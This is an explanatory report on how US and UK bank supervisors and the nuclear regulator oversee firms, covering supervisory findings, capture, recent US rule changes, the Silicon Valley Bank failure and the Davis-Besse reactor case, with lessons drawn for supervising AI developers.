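Several agencies supervise US banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks. State agencies supervise state-chartered banks alongside either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The federal agencies can act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices". Congress never defined that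 phrase. Examiners and courts have worked out its meaning case by case, and in practice it has been a very broad principle.

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2017), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises large banks from day to day. They were on its staff, and their figures end in 2014. They explain the methods without judging whether the methods succeed.

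### A team and a plan for each bank

In 2014 each of the largest firms that the New York Fed supervised had its own team of 8 to 21 people, averaging 12. Specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, added an average of 9 people per firm. Supervising ten AI developers with 21 people each would take about 210 officials, compared with 150 if each team had 15. The New York Fed also had analysts who compared firms with each other, and its supervision staff totaled about 675.

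A supervisory team's structure follows that of the bank. The team's head deals with the chief executive and the board, and a deputy meets the managers one level down. Financial analysts talk to the chief financial officer, while other members follow the main lines of business or matters such as bonuses and plans for surviving a crisis. To mislead the team, a bank would have to coordinate what quite a few people told different officials.

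The team starts each year by assessing the bank's biggest risks. The head of the team then uses this assessment to plan what to monitor and what to examine closely, leaving some time for surprises. A committee of senior officials from across the Federal Reserve sets the final priorities for the largest firms and reviews them twice a year. The bank doesn't see the plan, so it can't safely neglect the subjects it expects officials to skip.

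### Reports and meetings

In 2014, officials' work on the largest firms took the equivalent of 189 full-time staff. Formal examinations of single firms took up 25 of those staff, or 13%, while routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took up 113.

Teams can ask for any report or data that the bank produces. They receive standard regulatory returns, which allow comparison between banks, and daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly documents that the bank writes for its own use. No one could read all of this closely, so teams mostly look for changes since the last report. Reports to the board are especially useful because they show what the directors knew when they made a decision. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be the memo executives relied on when they approved a release.

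Supervisors use meetings to learn what the documents leave out. Some meetings have an agenda, and others are open-ended. Supervisors may ask "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They may also ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can be a sign of trouble. A vague answer doesn't result in a fine, but it can lead to a closer look, and the same supervisors propose the bank's rating at the end of the year.

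The Federal Reserve leaves the bank responsible for finding and managing its own risks, and focuses on whether the bank does this well. It also independently assesses the bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and its liquidity, the cash it can raise quickly. An AI supervisor could copy the review of risk management fairly directly, but without an agreed measure of safety, it would have no equivalent to capital to assess.

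### Examinations and comparisons between banks

When something in a report looks wrong, the team can investigate it informally or open a formal examination. In a formal examination, officials notify the bank and request information, write down the questions they mean to answer, test the bank's practices, record their conclusions, present them at a meeting and send a report. They may check individual transactions instead of relying on the bank's summary of them. Senior staff review each stage. Teams often prefer an informal investigation. It involves much the same meetings and tests but can start sooner, and it can also end in an order for the bank to change something.

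Other reviews cover the same subject at several banks at once. They help officials judge whether an unusual practice is a reasonable choice or a mistake, which is hard to do by looking at only one company. If four AI developers found that a new way of prompting their models doubled the score on a cyberattack test, an official could ask the fifth why it had not tried that method. Five companies are enough for such a comparison, but too few for most statistical analysis.

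The largest of these exercises was a yearly review of capital planning, which covered 33 firms in 2016. If the Federal Reserve objected to a firm's plan, it could restrict the firm's dividends and share buybacks. This gave banks an immediate reason to cooperate, because the restrictions would affect their shareholders within months.

### Ratings, findings and orders

At the end of the cycle, the team proposes a rating from 1, the best, to 5. The overall rating combines judgements on risk management, financial condition and the danger that other parts of the group pose to its insured bank, but it is generally not a simple average of them. For the largest firms, the committee of senior officials reviews all the ratings together and makes the final decision. A poor rating can prevent a bank from merging or opening branches. The rating is confidential, and few people inside the bank know it.

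Officials also send written findings, most often a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), which names a problem and sets a time for fixing it. The bank typically writes a plan, and the team checks whether the plan worked. Eisenbach and colleagues counted the actions that the New York Fed's largest firms received between January 2011 and November 2014, rounded to the nearest ten:

| Action | Number | What the bank has to do | Public? |
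|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | 1,340 | Fix an important problem within a reasonable time | No |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | 160 | Fix a serious, urgent or repeated problem at once | No |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | 20 | Fix several problems, often under restrictions in the meantime | No |
| Formal action, such as a cease-and-desist order | 20 | Comply, or face fines, limits on growth or forced sales of assets | Usually |

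The first two rows make up 97% of the total. If about a dozen firms shared them evenly, each received around 32 a year. Officials therefore get most of their results without a formal order, but they can issue one if a bank ignores them, without first trying every milder step. Bankers take supervisors' letters seriously because of this power, and a supervisor of AI developers that could only write letters would lack it.

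This process is slow. The MRAs that banks had resolved by November 2014 took 1.4 years on average, and 660 of the 1,340 were still open. Part of the delay came from officials waiting to see whether a repair would last, which is sensible for a bank's loan approvals. But in 1.4 years an AI developer may have replaced the model that the finding was about, so an AI supervisor would need much shorter deadlines, or findings about the company's procedures that carry over from one model to the next.

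### Evidence that supervision reduces risk

Supervisors spend more time on banks that already look weak, so a simple comparison would probably show closely supervised banks failing more often. Economists have avoided this problem by studying cases where supervision varied for reasons other than how weak a bank looked.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, who also worked on the New York Fed account, compares similar banks in different Federal Reserve districts. Records of officials' hours show that the largest banks in a district get extra attention, even after allowing for size, complexity and risk. A medium-sized bank may therefore get more attention than a very similar bank elsewhere because it ranks among the largest in its district. Among matched banks, those that got more attention held less risky loans, had less volatile results and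 were less sensitive to downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This suggests that supervision need not hold companies back. However, all of these banks were already supervised, so the study measured only the effect of extra attention.

Kandrac and Schlusche studied a sudden loss of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021). In 1983 the office that supervised thrifts (savings institutions that mostly made home loans) in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move, and examinations became less frequent while the office hired and trained replacements. Thrifts in the district then took more risk than thrifts elsewhere, failed more often, and cost more when they failed. Texas also suffered an oil and property bust in those years, so the result depends on how well the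 comparison separates the effects of the bust from those of reduced supervision. The study is still probably the most relevant of the three for a new AI agency, which could easily lose many experienced staff at once to the companies it supervises.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compares federal and state examiners under a policy that has them take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both used the same rating system. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed. The study shows that supervisory discretion affects outcomes and that a bank's treatment can depend on which agency examines it.

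Applying these findings to AI takes a good deal of guesswork. The studies could detect an effect because there were thousands of banks and thrifts, bad loans show up in the accounts, and failures were common enough to count. An AI supervisor would oversee five developers, and the harms it tries to prevent may be very rare, so it could do excellent work for ten years without anyone being able to prove it. The studies also all looked at variations in supervision within a system that already had capital requirements, deposit insurance and the power to close a bank. None compared supervision with a better set of rules.

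### Capture and what agencies do about it

Capture can happen in two ways. In material capture, an official goes easy on a company for personal gain, usually in the hope of a well-paid job there. In cultural capture, which doesn't require corruption, an official spends so much time with the company's impressive and friendly staff that the staff's view of a problem starts to seem like common sense.

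The evidence for material capture in banking is weaker than one might expect. Agarwal and co-authors found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi tracked regulators' careers and found that more of them left for private employers when enforcement was intense. One would expect the opposite if banks mainly rewarded leniency. It seems more likely that banks pay for people who understand complicated requirements. Both findings are averages, so they can't rule out individual favours.

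Cultural capture is harder to measure, and most of the evidence comes from people describing their own work. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to review its supervision. His 2009 report, based on staff interviews, described too much deference to banks and a culture in which people hesitated to speak up. We can't tell from the report how many decisions these problems changed, but the interviewees had little reason to invent them. Cultural capture also seems the more likely danger for AI officials who came from the same universities and laboratories as the people they question.

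Agencies use several remedies, and most of them cost something.

- Rotation moves officials to another bank before they get too close to one. The Federal Reserve sets a limit of five years, but heads of the New York Fed's largest teams stayed only about 2.3 years on average. At that rate the official may be leaving just as he or she understands the company.
- Offices can be kept separate. Teams in New York spent about 90% of their hours at the banks in the decade before 2014, but only 55% in 2014, as the New York Fed began bringing them back to its own building. Remote access to banks' systems had made this easier.
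- Cooling-off periods delay a move to industry. A senior examiner generally can't take a job at a bank he or she recently supervised for one year after leaving the agency. A longer ban would be stricter, but in AI, where a handful of companies employ many of the specialists, it might put people off joining the agency at all.
- Reviews across several firms, and committees that approve ratings, let officials without ties to a bank challenge the team that has them.
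- A second supervisor can show up a lenient first one, as happened when federal and state examiners took turns. The bank then has to answer two sets of questions.

*Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that the OCC had safeguards against capture but could manage the risk better, including by keeping fuller records of how examiners reached their conclusions. If an examiner drafts a serious finding and the letter to the bank contains only a mild one, a record of the change allows somebody to ask who made it and why.

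### Secrecy and accountability

Outsiders can do little of this checking. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, says public information is scarce because supervisors rely on banks' confidential data and many of their own actions are secret. In the figures above, only the formal actions, about 1% of the total, were of a kind the Federal Reserve usually publishes.

Secrecy is partly justified because bankers will say more in private and news of a poor rating could start a run on the bank. The second reason is weaker for AI developers, which have no depositors, although publishing details of an unfixed security flaw would help attackers. Secrecy also protects officials who miss problems and prevents banks from disputing findings in public.

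Partial disclosure can be useful. Eisenbach and colleagues published the number of findings and how long they stayed open without naming the banks. An AI supervisor could do the same every year, though with only five developers it would have to group the figures carefully so that readers couldn't work out which company had the most findings. Even a total would show whether the agency had stopped issuing findings or stopped following up on them.

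### Britain before and after 2008

Before the crisis, Britain relied heavily on broad principles and on relationships with firms. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which took on its full powers in 2001, also had detailed rules but put increasing weight on short principles, such as a duty to act "with due skill, care and diligence". Supervisors were supposed to stay in touch with each firm and concentrate on those that posed the greatest risk. They generally trusted senior managers to choose a sound business strategy.

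Northern Rock was a mortgage lender that depended on constant borrowing in financial markets. When those markets froze in 2007, it ran out of funding and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal audit, published the next year, found that its supervisors had not engaged with the bank enough. They had allowed up to three years between full assessments and had set no programme for reducing the bank's risks. The FSA had discretion and the right to ask questions, but for long periods it didn't use them. The *Turner Review* (2009), by the FSA's chairman, also criticised its broader approach to supervision, including checking firms' systems and controls while giving little scrutiny to their business models.

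In response, the FSA first made its supervision more intensive, and in 2013 the British government replaced the FSA with two authorities. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' safety, and a separate authority supervises their conduct. The PRA still describes its approach as based on judgement, but it places each firm on a five-stage scale of how close it is to failure and expects to act more forcefully as a firm moves closer. Banks also face stricter rules on capital and liquidity, and since 2016 named senior managers have been personally accountable for particular areas.

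The scale is the part most worth copying for AI because it makes inaction visible inside the agency. Once officials have moved a firm up a stage, someone has to explain if nothing else changes. An AI version would need to measure something other than closeness to failure, perhaps how dangerous a developer's best model is and how well its safeguards have held up.

### The American effort to narrow examiners' discretion

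American regulators have recently moved to restrict supervisory judgement. On 18 November 2025, the Federal Reserve Board (2025) released principles directing its examiners to concentrate on "material financial risks". According to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles as Fed Governor Barr cautions against narrowing oversight* (2025), examiners are to put these ahead of shortcomings in procedure or documentation. Michelle Bowman, who is in charge of supervision, said the approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about sharpening it. Sweet (2025) reported that trade groups praised the change and that Bowman's predecessor, Michael Barr, criticised it. Bloomberg's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) reported that Bowman planned to cut the supervision and regulation division's staff by roughly 30%.

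One of the principles weakens a defence against capture. Examiners of holding companies must rely "to the maximum extent possible" on the work of the subsidiary bank's main state or federal supervisor (KPMG, 2025). This saves banks from answering the same question twice, but it also makes the holding company's examiners less likely to notice if the main supervisor is lenient, as state examiners often were in the study by Agarwal and co-authors.

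The OCC and the FDIC went further and wrote their limits into a binding regulation, which they issued on 27 August 2026 and published in the Federal Register (2026). It defines an unsafe or unsound practice for the first time, and separates three responses:

| Response | When examiners may use it | What the bank has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement for an unsafe or unsound practice | The practice is imprudent and either has materially harmed the bank's finances or, if continued, is likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Comply with a formal order |
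| Matter requiring attention | The practice is imprudent and has caused such harm, or could reasonably be expected to cause it or a material risk to the fund in foreseeable conditions; or the bank has broken a banking law | Correct the problem |
| Supervisory observation | Officials see a weakness that falls short of an MRA | Nothing |

Examiners are not allowed to track whether a bank acts on an observation, or to turn it into an MRA merely because the bank ignored it. They can still take the underlying weakness into account in the bank's rating, so a cautious bank will probably keep fixing some of these problems.

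One change from earlier practice is that the test for enforcement is now whether harm is "likely". Many courts had used a definition from 1966, under which a practice was unsafe if its "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Some commenters on the proposal wanted a number, such as 51%, but the agencies refused to set one, or to say how large a "material" harm must be or over what period to judge it. The regulation therefore limits discretion with a new principle, but leaves examiners to interpret it using their judgement, based on "objective facts and sound reasoning".

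Because the definition gives no time period, an examiner and a banker could both apply it honestly and reach opposite answers. Suppose an imprudent practice has a 5% chance each year of destroying a bank. Harm is unlikely this year, but the chance that it happens at some point in 14 years is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Critics also objected that a test of likelihood would keep examiners from acting on improbable disasters until it was too late. The agencies reply that the MRA test is easier to meet and covers a range of foreseeable outcomes. They say it would have allowed a finding in 2022 about the effect of rising interest rates on Silicon Valley Bank, which failed the following year.

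Supporters of the regulation have reasonable complaints about the old system. American Action Forum, a think tank that favours smaller government, argues that examiners used their discretion to pursue matters that had little to do with a bank's health, and that MRAs, though informal, often had the effect of orders. One commenter told the agencies that MRAs had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private dealings with each bank. The agencies add that minor paperwork takes boards' time and money away from serious risks. The OCC expects the change to save the banks it supervises more than $100 million a year, partly because they will hire fewer consultants to deal with findings.

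Opponents answer that poor procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, and that in 2008 regulations could not keep up with banks' new products. The agencies say the claim about procedures doesn't match their experience. They concede that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of a risk and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, although they think this unlikely. Neither side has produced a figure for how often a finding about procedure came before a serious loss. Such a figure would help a great deal, and the agencies are best placed to compile it because they hold the confidential records.

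This standard would suit AI badly. It measures harm by the bank's own capital, loans, earnings, liquidity and exposure to markets, but a developer whose model helped someone attack a hospital might lose very little money itself. One commenter made much the same point about large banks that pass their risks on to others. The agencies found a similar problem with individual bankers. Under the proposal, an employee whose misconduct was too small to harm a giant bank materially could have gone unpunished and then repeated it at a smaller one, so the agencies removed individuals from the final regulation. An AI supervisor also has little to examine before anything goes wrong except a company's procedures, such as how it tests its models and who can overrule the testers. If officials had to show that harm was likely before requiring a change, they might seldom be able to require one.

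The regulation takes effect on 2 November 2026, but some of the changes have already begun. The OCC's revised manuals applied from 27 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), a law firm's guide for banks. Under these manuals, examiners should close an MRA once the bank has fixed the problem and somebody has verified the fix, without waiting to see whether it lasts. The OCC has also proposed a regulation that would limit MRAs for breaches of law to "substantive" violations, and took comments on it until 1 October.

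The Federal Reserve did not join the regulation. In April 2026 it revised its own principles to reserve MRAs for problems with a "significant probability of significant harm", but later leaders could withdraw this guidance much more easily than the OCC and FDIC could repeal their regulation. State supervisors had asked the two agencies to wait for the Federal Reserve, and some have not changed their own practice. Crowell & Moring warns that a state examiner in New York may still write a formal finding about a weakness that a federal examiner at the same bank records only as an observation.

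## Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse: warning signs not acted on in time

A written finding protects the public only if the company fixes the problem or officials make it. In two American cases, officials in constant contact with a company saw signs of serious trouble and acted too late. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 with 31 findings still open. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, workers found in March 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, three months after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had agreed to let the plant keep running.

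### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors. They kept far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covers, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. In 2022 rising interest rates cut the value of the bonds, and the start-ups began drawing down their cash. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and wanted to raise capital. Depositors took out more than $40 billion the next day. Managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, and California's bank regulator closed SVB that morning.

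The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor, and its San Francisco branch handled daily supervision. After the bank failed, Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised SVB reviewed their colleagues' work. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to that review warns that the staff wrote the review with hindsight and in about six weeks. But they could read internal messages and interview the people involved, so their account is unusually detailed.

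| Date | What supervisors did or learned | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Planned hours of supervision fall by over 40% while the bank grows | Satisfactory every year, and "Strong" for the bank's liquidity |
| Early 2021 | SVB passes $100 billion in assets, and a new team of up to 20 people starts to replace one of about 8 | The old team's last ratings, in May and July, are the same |
| 2 November 2021 | Six findings on liquidity | No change; officials consider a downgrade and postpone it |
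| 31 May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit, all for immediate attention | No change |
| July 2022 | SVB starts to fail its own liquidity stress test | No change |
| 17 August 2022 | First downgrade since at least 2017 | Governance "Deficient-1", the bank overall "less than satisfactory", liquidity still satisfactory |
| 15 November 2022 | One finding on interest rate models | Officials plan another downgrade |
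| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve Board and use SVB as an example of a bank at risk | No change |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails | The planned downgrade is unfinished |

A "Deficient-1" rating creates a presumption that officials will take at least informal enforcement action, so the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco began drafting a memorandum of understanding in August 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* says the drafting took more than seven months, and Silicon Valley Bank failed before anyone delivered the memorandum. Several offices had to agree on the text, and they waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything.

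Earlier delays had similar causes. The new team noticed weak management in autumn 2021, but the old team had called the bank satisfactory a few months before, and officials thought they needed more evidence to contradict that judgment. The San Francisco Fed had the formal power to change ratings but in practice sought agreement from staff in Washington. Since 2018, supervisors had also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not support it. SVB was also very profitable, which made its poor controls look less urgent.

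Nobody higher up corrected this. The Federal Reserve found that its Washington staff had rated the San Francisco Fed's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022. Those staff had taken part in many of the decisions they were rating.

Secrecy made some supervisory steps harder. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that senior officials considered removing him from the board when they discussed the downgrade, but decided against it partly because his removal might have signalled to the market that SVB was in decline.

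SVB's 31 open findings were about three times the number at similar banks, and the oldest dated from June 2019. Thirteen concerned computer systems, data or information security. Six concerned liquidity, and only one, from November 2022, concerned interest rates. Examiners had seen SVB exceed its own limits on interest rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but had raised this only as advice or in conversation. They had postponed a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023.

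### Weak rules or weak supervision

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide whether to apply them to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve gave banks like SVB lighter requirements, with long transition periods. It also raised the threshold for its large-bank supervision programme from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed SVB's move to a larger supervisory team by at least three years.

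The most relevant requirement that SVB did not have to meet was the full liquidity coverage ratio. This is the value of the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash, divided by the cash it would expect to lose in 30 days of stress, and it must be at least 100%. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB would have been below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022, with ratios of 99.3% that March, 73.2% in September and 82.6% in February 2023. SVB would have passed the reduced version that it was due to face from late 2023.

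The old rules would also have made SVB subtract some of its unrealised losses on bonds from its capital. That would have lowered its main capital ratio at the end of 2022 from 12.1% to 10.4%, still above the required 7%.

Michael Barr, who oversaw the review as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, blamed both the standards and the supervision, according to Legal Dive. American Action Forum rejected the criticism of the 2018 changes and pointed to inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors already had plenty of tools but had turned examination into something like management consulting, and that they should focus on core financial risks.

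The stricter rules would probably not have saved the bank by themselves. To meet the full ratio in February 2023, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, a tenth of the $140 billion that depositors withdrew or managers expected them to withdraw over two days. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* also says that higher requirements "may not have prevented" the failure. The rules might have helped earlier, because SVB would have had to publish its ratio every quarter and might have changed course in 2022. SVB might instead have reduced its foreign business to stay outside the rules.

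Stronger evidence against the supervisors is that SVB apparently broke a rule that did apply to it. From 1 July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under its own stress test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Managers and supervisors called the 30-day shortfall "operational", meaning that SVB had assets but had not arranged to turn them into cash quickly enough. Federal Reserve staff concluded in *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the review, that this was an apparent violation and that a finding for immediate attention would have been appropriate.

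Still, the two explanations overlap. Officials whose superiors keep telling them to reduce the burden on banks are less likely to treat a breach as one. The witness's complaint about priorities fits the list of open findings well, and supporters of the Federal Reserve's 2025 principles could cite it. But the review also attributes delays to the higher standard of proof, and the OCC and FDIC's 2026 regulation raises the standard again for the banks those agencies supervise. The agencies say the regulation would still have allowed a finding at SVB. That is not very reassuring, because the bank had received 54 findings since 2019, and another would not have helped much unless somebody enforced it.

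### What a fixed trigger would have done at SVB

A fixed trigger is a measurable condition that obliges officials to take a stated step. American banking has used such triggers since the early 1990s under a system called "prompt corrective action", which imposes tighter restrictions on a bank as its capital falls through set levels. SVB's reported capital stayed above all of these levels, so the restrictions never took effect.

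In 2011, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) told regulators to consider adding triggers that don't depend on capital, and it reminded Congress of this after Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) estimated that SVB's failure would cost the deposit insurance fund $20 billion. It found that the Federal Reserve's procedures for moving from a finding to enforcement were often unclear. According to regreport.info's *Delay in taking early action against failed banks* (2024), GAO asked Congress to consider non-capital triggers and asked the Federal Reserve to adopt measurable criteria. The FDIC planned to tell examiners to "require" escalation in certain situations instead of "consider" it.

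Several conditions could have served at SVB.

| Possible trigger | When SVB would have met it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the bank's own interest rate limits | On and off from 2017 | Banks that set themselves cautious limits |
| Full liquidity coverage ratio below 100% | 31 March 2022 | Banks with a small, brief shortfall |
| Shortfall in the bank's own 30-day stress test | July 2022 | Banks that test themselves severely |
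| No enforcement action 60 days after a "Deficient" rating | 16 October 2022 | Sound banks with poor paperwork or controls |

Triggers based on a bank's own models are easy to manipulate. In April 2022 SVB dealt with a breach of its interest rate limit by assuming that deposits would stay longer. In October it changed two assumptions in its stress test. One change cut the liquidity it appeared to need by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. None of these changes made the bank safer. The liquidity coverage ratio is harder to manipulate because regulators set its main assumptions, although the withdrawals they assumed were much slower than those SVB suffered.

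To estimate how many false alarms would be acceptable, let p be the share of alarms that are real, B the damage that early action prevents when an alarm is real, and C the cost of acting on a false one. The trigger is worth having if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If early action would have saved half of the $20 billion, and only one alarm in 100 is real, then B is $10 billion and the trigger pays for itself as long as a false alarm costs less than about $101 million. Making a healthy bank move $8 billion from bonds into cash for a year, at a loss of one percentage point of interest, would cost it $80 million, so the trigger would just pay for itself. If only one alarm in 200 were real, the limit would be about $50 million, and the trigger would cost more than it saved.

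The saving is hard to estimate because SVB might have had to sell bonds at a loss in 2022 to raise the cash. The announcement of such a sale set off the run in 2023. But the losses were smaller in early 2022, and the bank could have arranged to borrow against its bonds instead.

The 60-day trigger would apply to far more banks. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, said in 2025 that about two-thirds of large financial institutions had unsatisfactory ratings in the first half of 2024, although most met expectations for capital and liquidity. She was criticizing the ratings. If she is right, the trigger should lead to a mild requirement, such as a deadline for a written plan, with growth limits only for banks that miss it.

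### Resident inspectors and the nuclear rulebook

The NRC began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A site usually has at least two. They have offices there, can enter almost any part of the plant without notice, attend the operator's daily meetings, watch tests and read its internal fault reports. They work for the NRC's regional office, which sends specialists for longer inspections and moves residents to another site after some years.

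Besides having these inspectors, each plant must follow detailed rules in its licence, called technical specifications. These set limits on how the reactor may run and require the operator to take specified actions if the reactor exceeds one. Davis-Besse's specifications allowed no leakage through the metal that holds in the reactor's cooling water. If the operator found such a leak, it had to start shutting down the reactor within hours. The specifications allowed up to one gallon a minute of leakage from an unknown source, which might be a harmless valve leak.

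In 2000 the NRC also introduced a form of fixed trigger. It scores each plant's performance indicators and inspection findings by colour, from green to red, and worse colours lead to more inspection. Davis-Besse's scores before the discovery were all green.

### How the NRC came to accept a later shutdown at Davis-Besse

Cooling water in this type of reactor contains boric acid. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor's lid, or vessel head, and carry the control rods that regulate the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and leaves acid behind, which can dissolve the ordinary steel of the head. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry considered this danger in 1993 and concluded, with the NRC's agreement, that severe damage was unlikely because somebody would detect a leak first.

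There were signs of a leak at Davis-Besse for years. From 1999, workers had to change filters in the plant's radiation monitors unusually often because rust and boric acid clogged them. During the 2000 refuelling shutdown, staff showed a resident inspector evidence of rust and boric acid on the reactor vessel head. The operator, FirstEnergy, then restarted the reactor without removing all the deposits, so nobody could see the metal underneath. Measured leakage of unknown origin stayed well below one gallon a minute. The strict rule against leaks through the metal never took effect because no one had established where the water came from.

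Early in 2001, operators of another plant, Oconee in South Carolina, found cracks around its nozzles. Such a crack could let a nozzle shoot out of the head and drain cooling water from the reactor. That August the NRC asked operators about their inspections and said that the plants most prone to cracking should be inspected by 31 December. This was a request, and missing the date had no automatic consequence. The operators of nearly all those plants complied or agreed to comply. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

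In November 2001 NRC staff drafted an order that would have shut down Davis-Besse by the end of the year. The agency had not ordered a plant to shut down for safety reasons since 1987. FirstEnergy then offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February 2002, run it slightly cooler in the meantime and take extra precautions in case of an accident. The NRC accepted in early December and never issued the order.

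The NRC's estimate of the added risk of reactor core damage was above one in 100,000 a year, more than its guidelines would normally allow. The estimate was also too low, because it covered cracked nozzles but not damage to the reactor head itself. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about how thoroughly it had inspected the head in earlier years. In a 2006 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that employees had knowingly made false statements to the agency.

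The plant shut down on 16 February as agreed. On 5 March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle happened to find a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that it went all the way through 6.63 inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel liner, not designed for the purpose, still held back the reactor's pressure.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* (2002) concluded that the damage was preventable. It blamed the operator for neglecting safety problems, and the NRC for failing to bring together what it knew when assessing the plant. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force* page, senior managers endorsed 49 of the 51 recommendations.

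In a separate, harsher review of the delayed shutdown, the NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost had largely driven the decision, and that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman rejected this account and defended the decision as technical. The NRC left the inspector general's report off the agenda for a meeting on the task force's findings. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a group opposed to nuclear power, criticised the agency in its *Davis-Besse* presentation for dropping the shutdown order.

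Cost and technical judgement are hard to separate here. The staff's deadline, drafted order and risk estimate, which was above their own guideline, all favoured shutting down the plant. The case for waiting rested on FirstEnergy's assurances, some of them false, and a compromise that would bring the shutdown forward by six weeks. The compromise looked reasonable compared with FirstEnergy's plan, but much less so compared with the NRC's own date.

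### A deadline or an earlier inspection rule

If the NRC had made the December date binding, Davis-Besse would have closed 47 days earlier. The plant produced about 900 megawatts, so it would have lost roughly a million megawatt-hours, worth about $30 million at an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour. That is a small cost for reducing the risk of a reactor accident. False alarms would have been few, because only a plant that was prone to cracking and had missed the date would have had to close. Several plants that did inspect found cracked nozzles, though none had a hole like the one at Davis-Besse.

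Even so, that trigger would have come very late. The hole took years to form, so closing the reactor in December would have avoided only the last seven weeks of danger. A rule that forbade restarting a reactor until workers had cleaned and inspected the whole head would probably have revealed the problem in 2000, or perhaps earlier. It would also have lengthened refuelling at 69 American reactors of this type and exposed workers to more radiation, and most of the inspections would have found nothing. In 1993, when the experts thought severe damage unlikely, many people would have called that wasteful. The NRC ordered regular inspections in February 2003, and set their frequency at each plant according to the head's age and operating temperature.

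### Having information and using it

The Federal Reserve's staff did not foresee how fast SVB's depositors could leave, and the NRC did not know about the hole at Davis-Besse. But each supervisor knew enough to justify a step it had the power to take, and delayed while it looked for stronger evidence or negotiated. More access would have helped at Davis-Besse, where the operator concealed information, but would have helped less at SVB, where supervisors had already seen the failed stress tests.

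Continuing contact between supervisors and a company may even encourage delay, because another examination is due next quarter, the company is still partway through a repair, and a new promise can seem like progress. SVB, for example, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Supervisors could have cited the bank for breaking a rule but did not, because it was looking for a replacement.

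A fixed trigger can counter this without removing all discretion. The law could make a consequence automatic unless a named senior official signs a statement explaining why it should not apply. At SVB, an official who wanted to stop the consequence would have had to explain in writing why an $18 billion shortfall was acceptable. A false alarm would often require only a written explanation, although an official under pressure might sign too easily.

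For an AI developer, the condition might be that a model exceeds a set score on a cyberattack test, or that a serious finding stays open for 30 days. Access to the model would then stop until the developer fixed the problem or an official signed the statement. The regulator would have to control the test, since a developer might otherwise change the test's assumptions, as SVB changed its own. The regulator would also need people to examine what the test left out, because Davis-Besse's scores were all green while acid was dissolving the reactor head.

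## The EU AI Act: binding duties with structured dialogue

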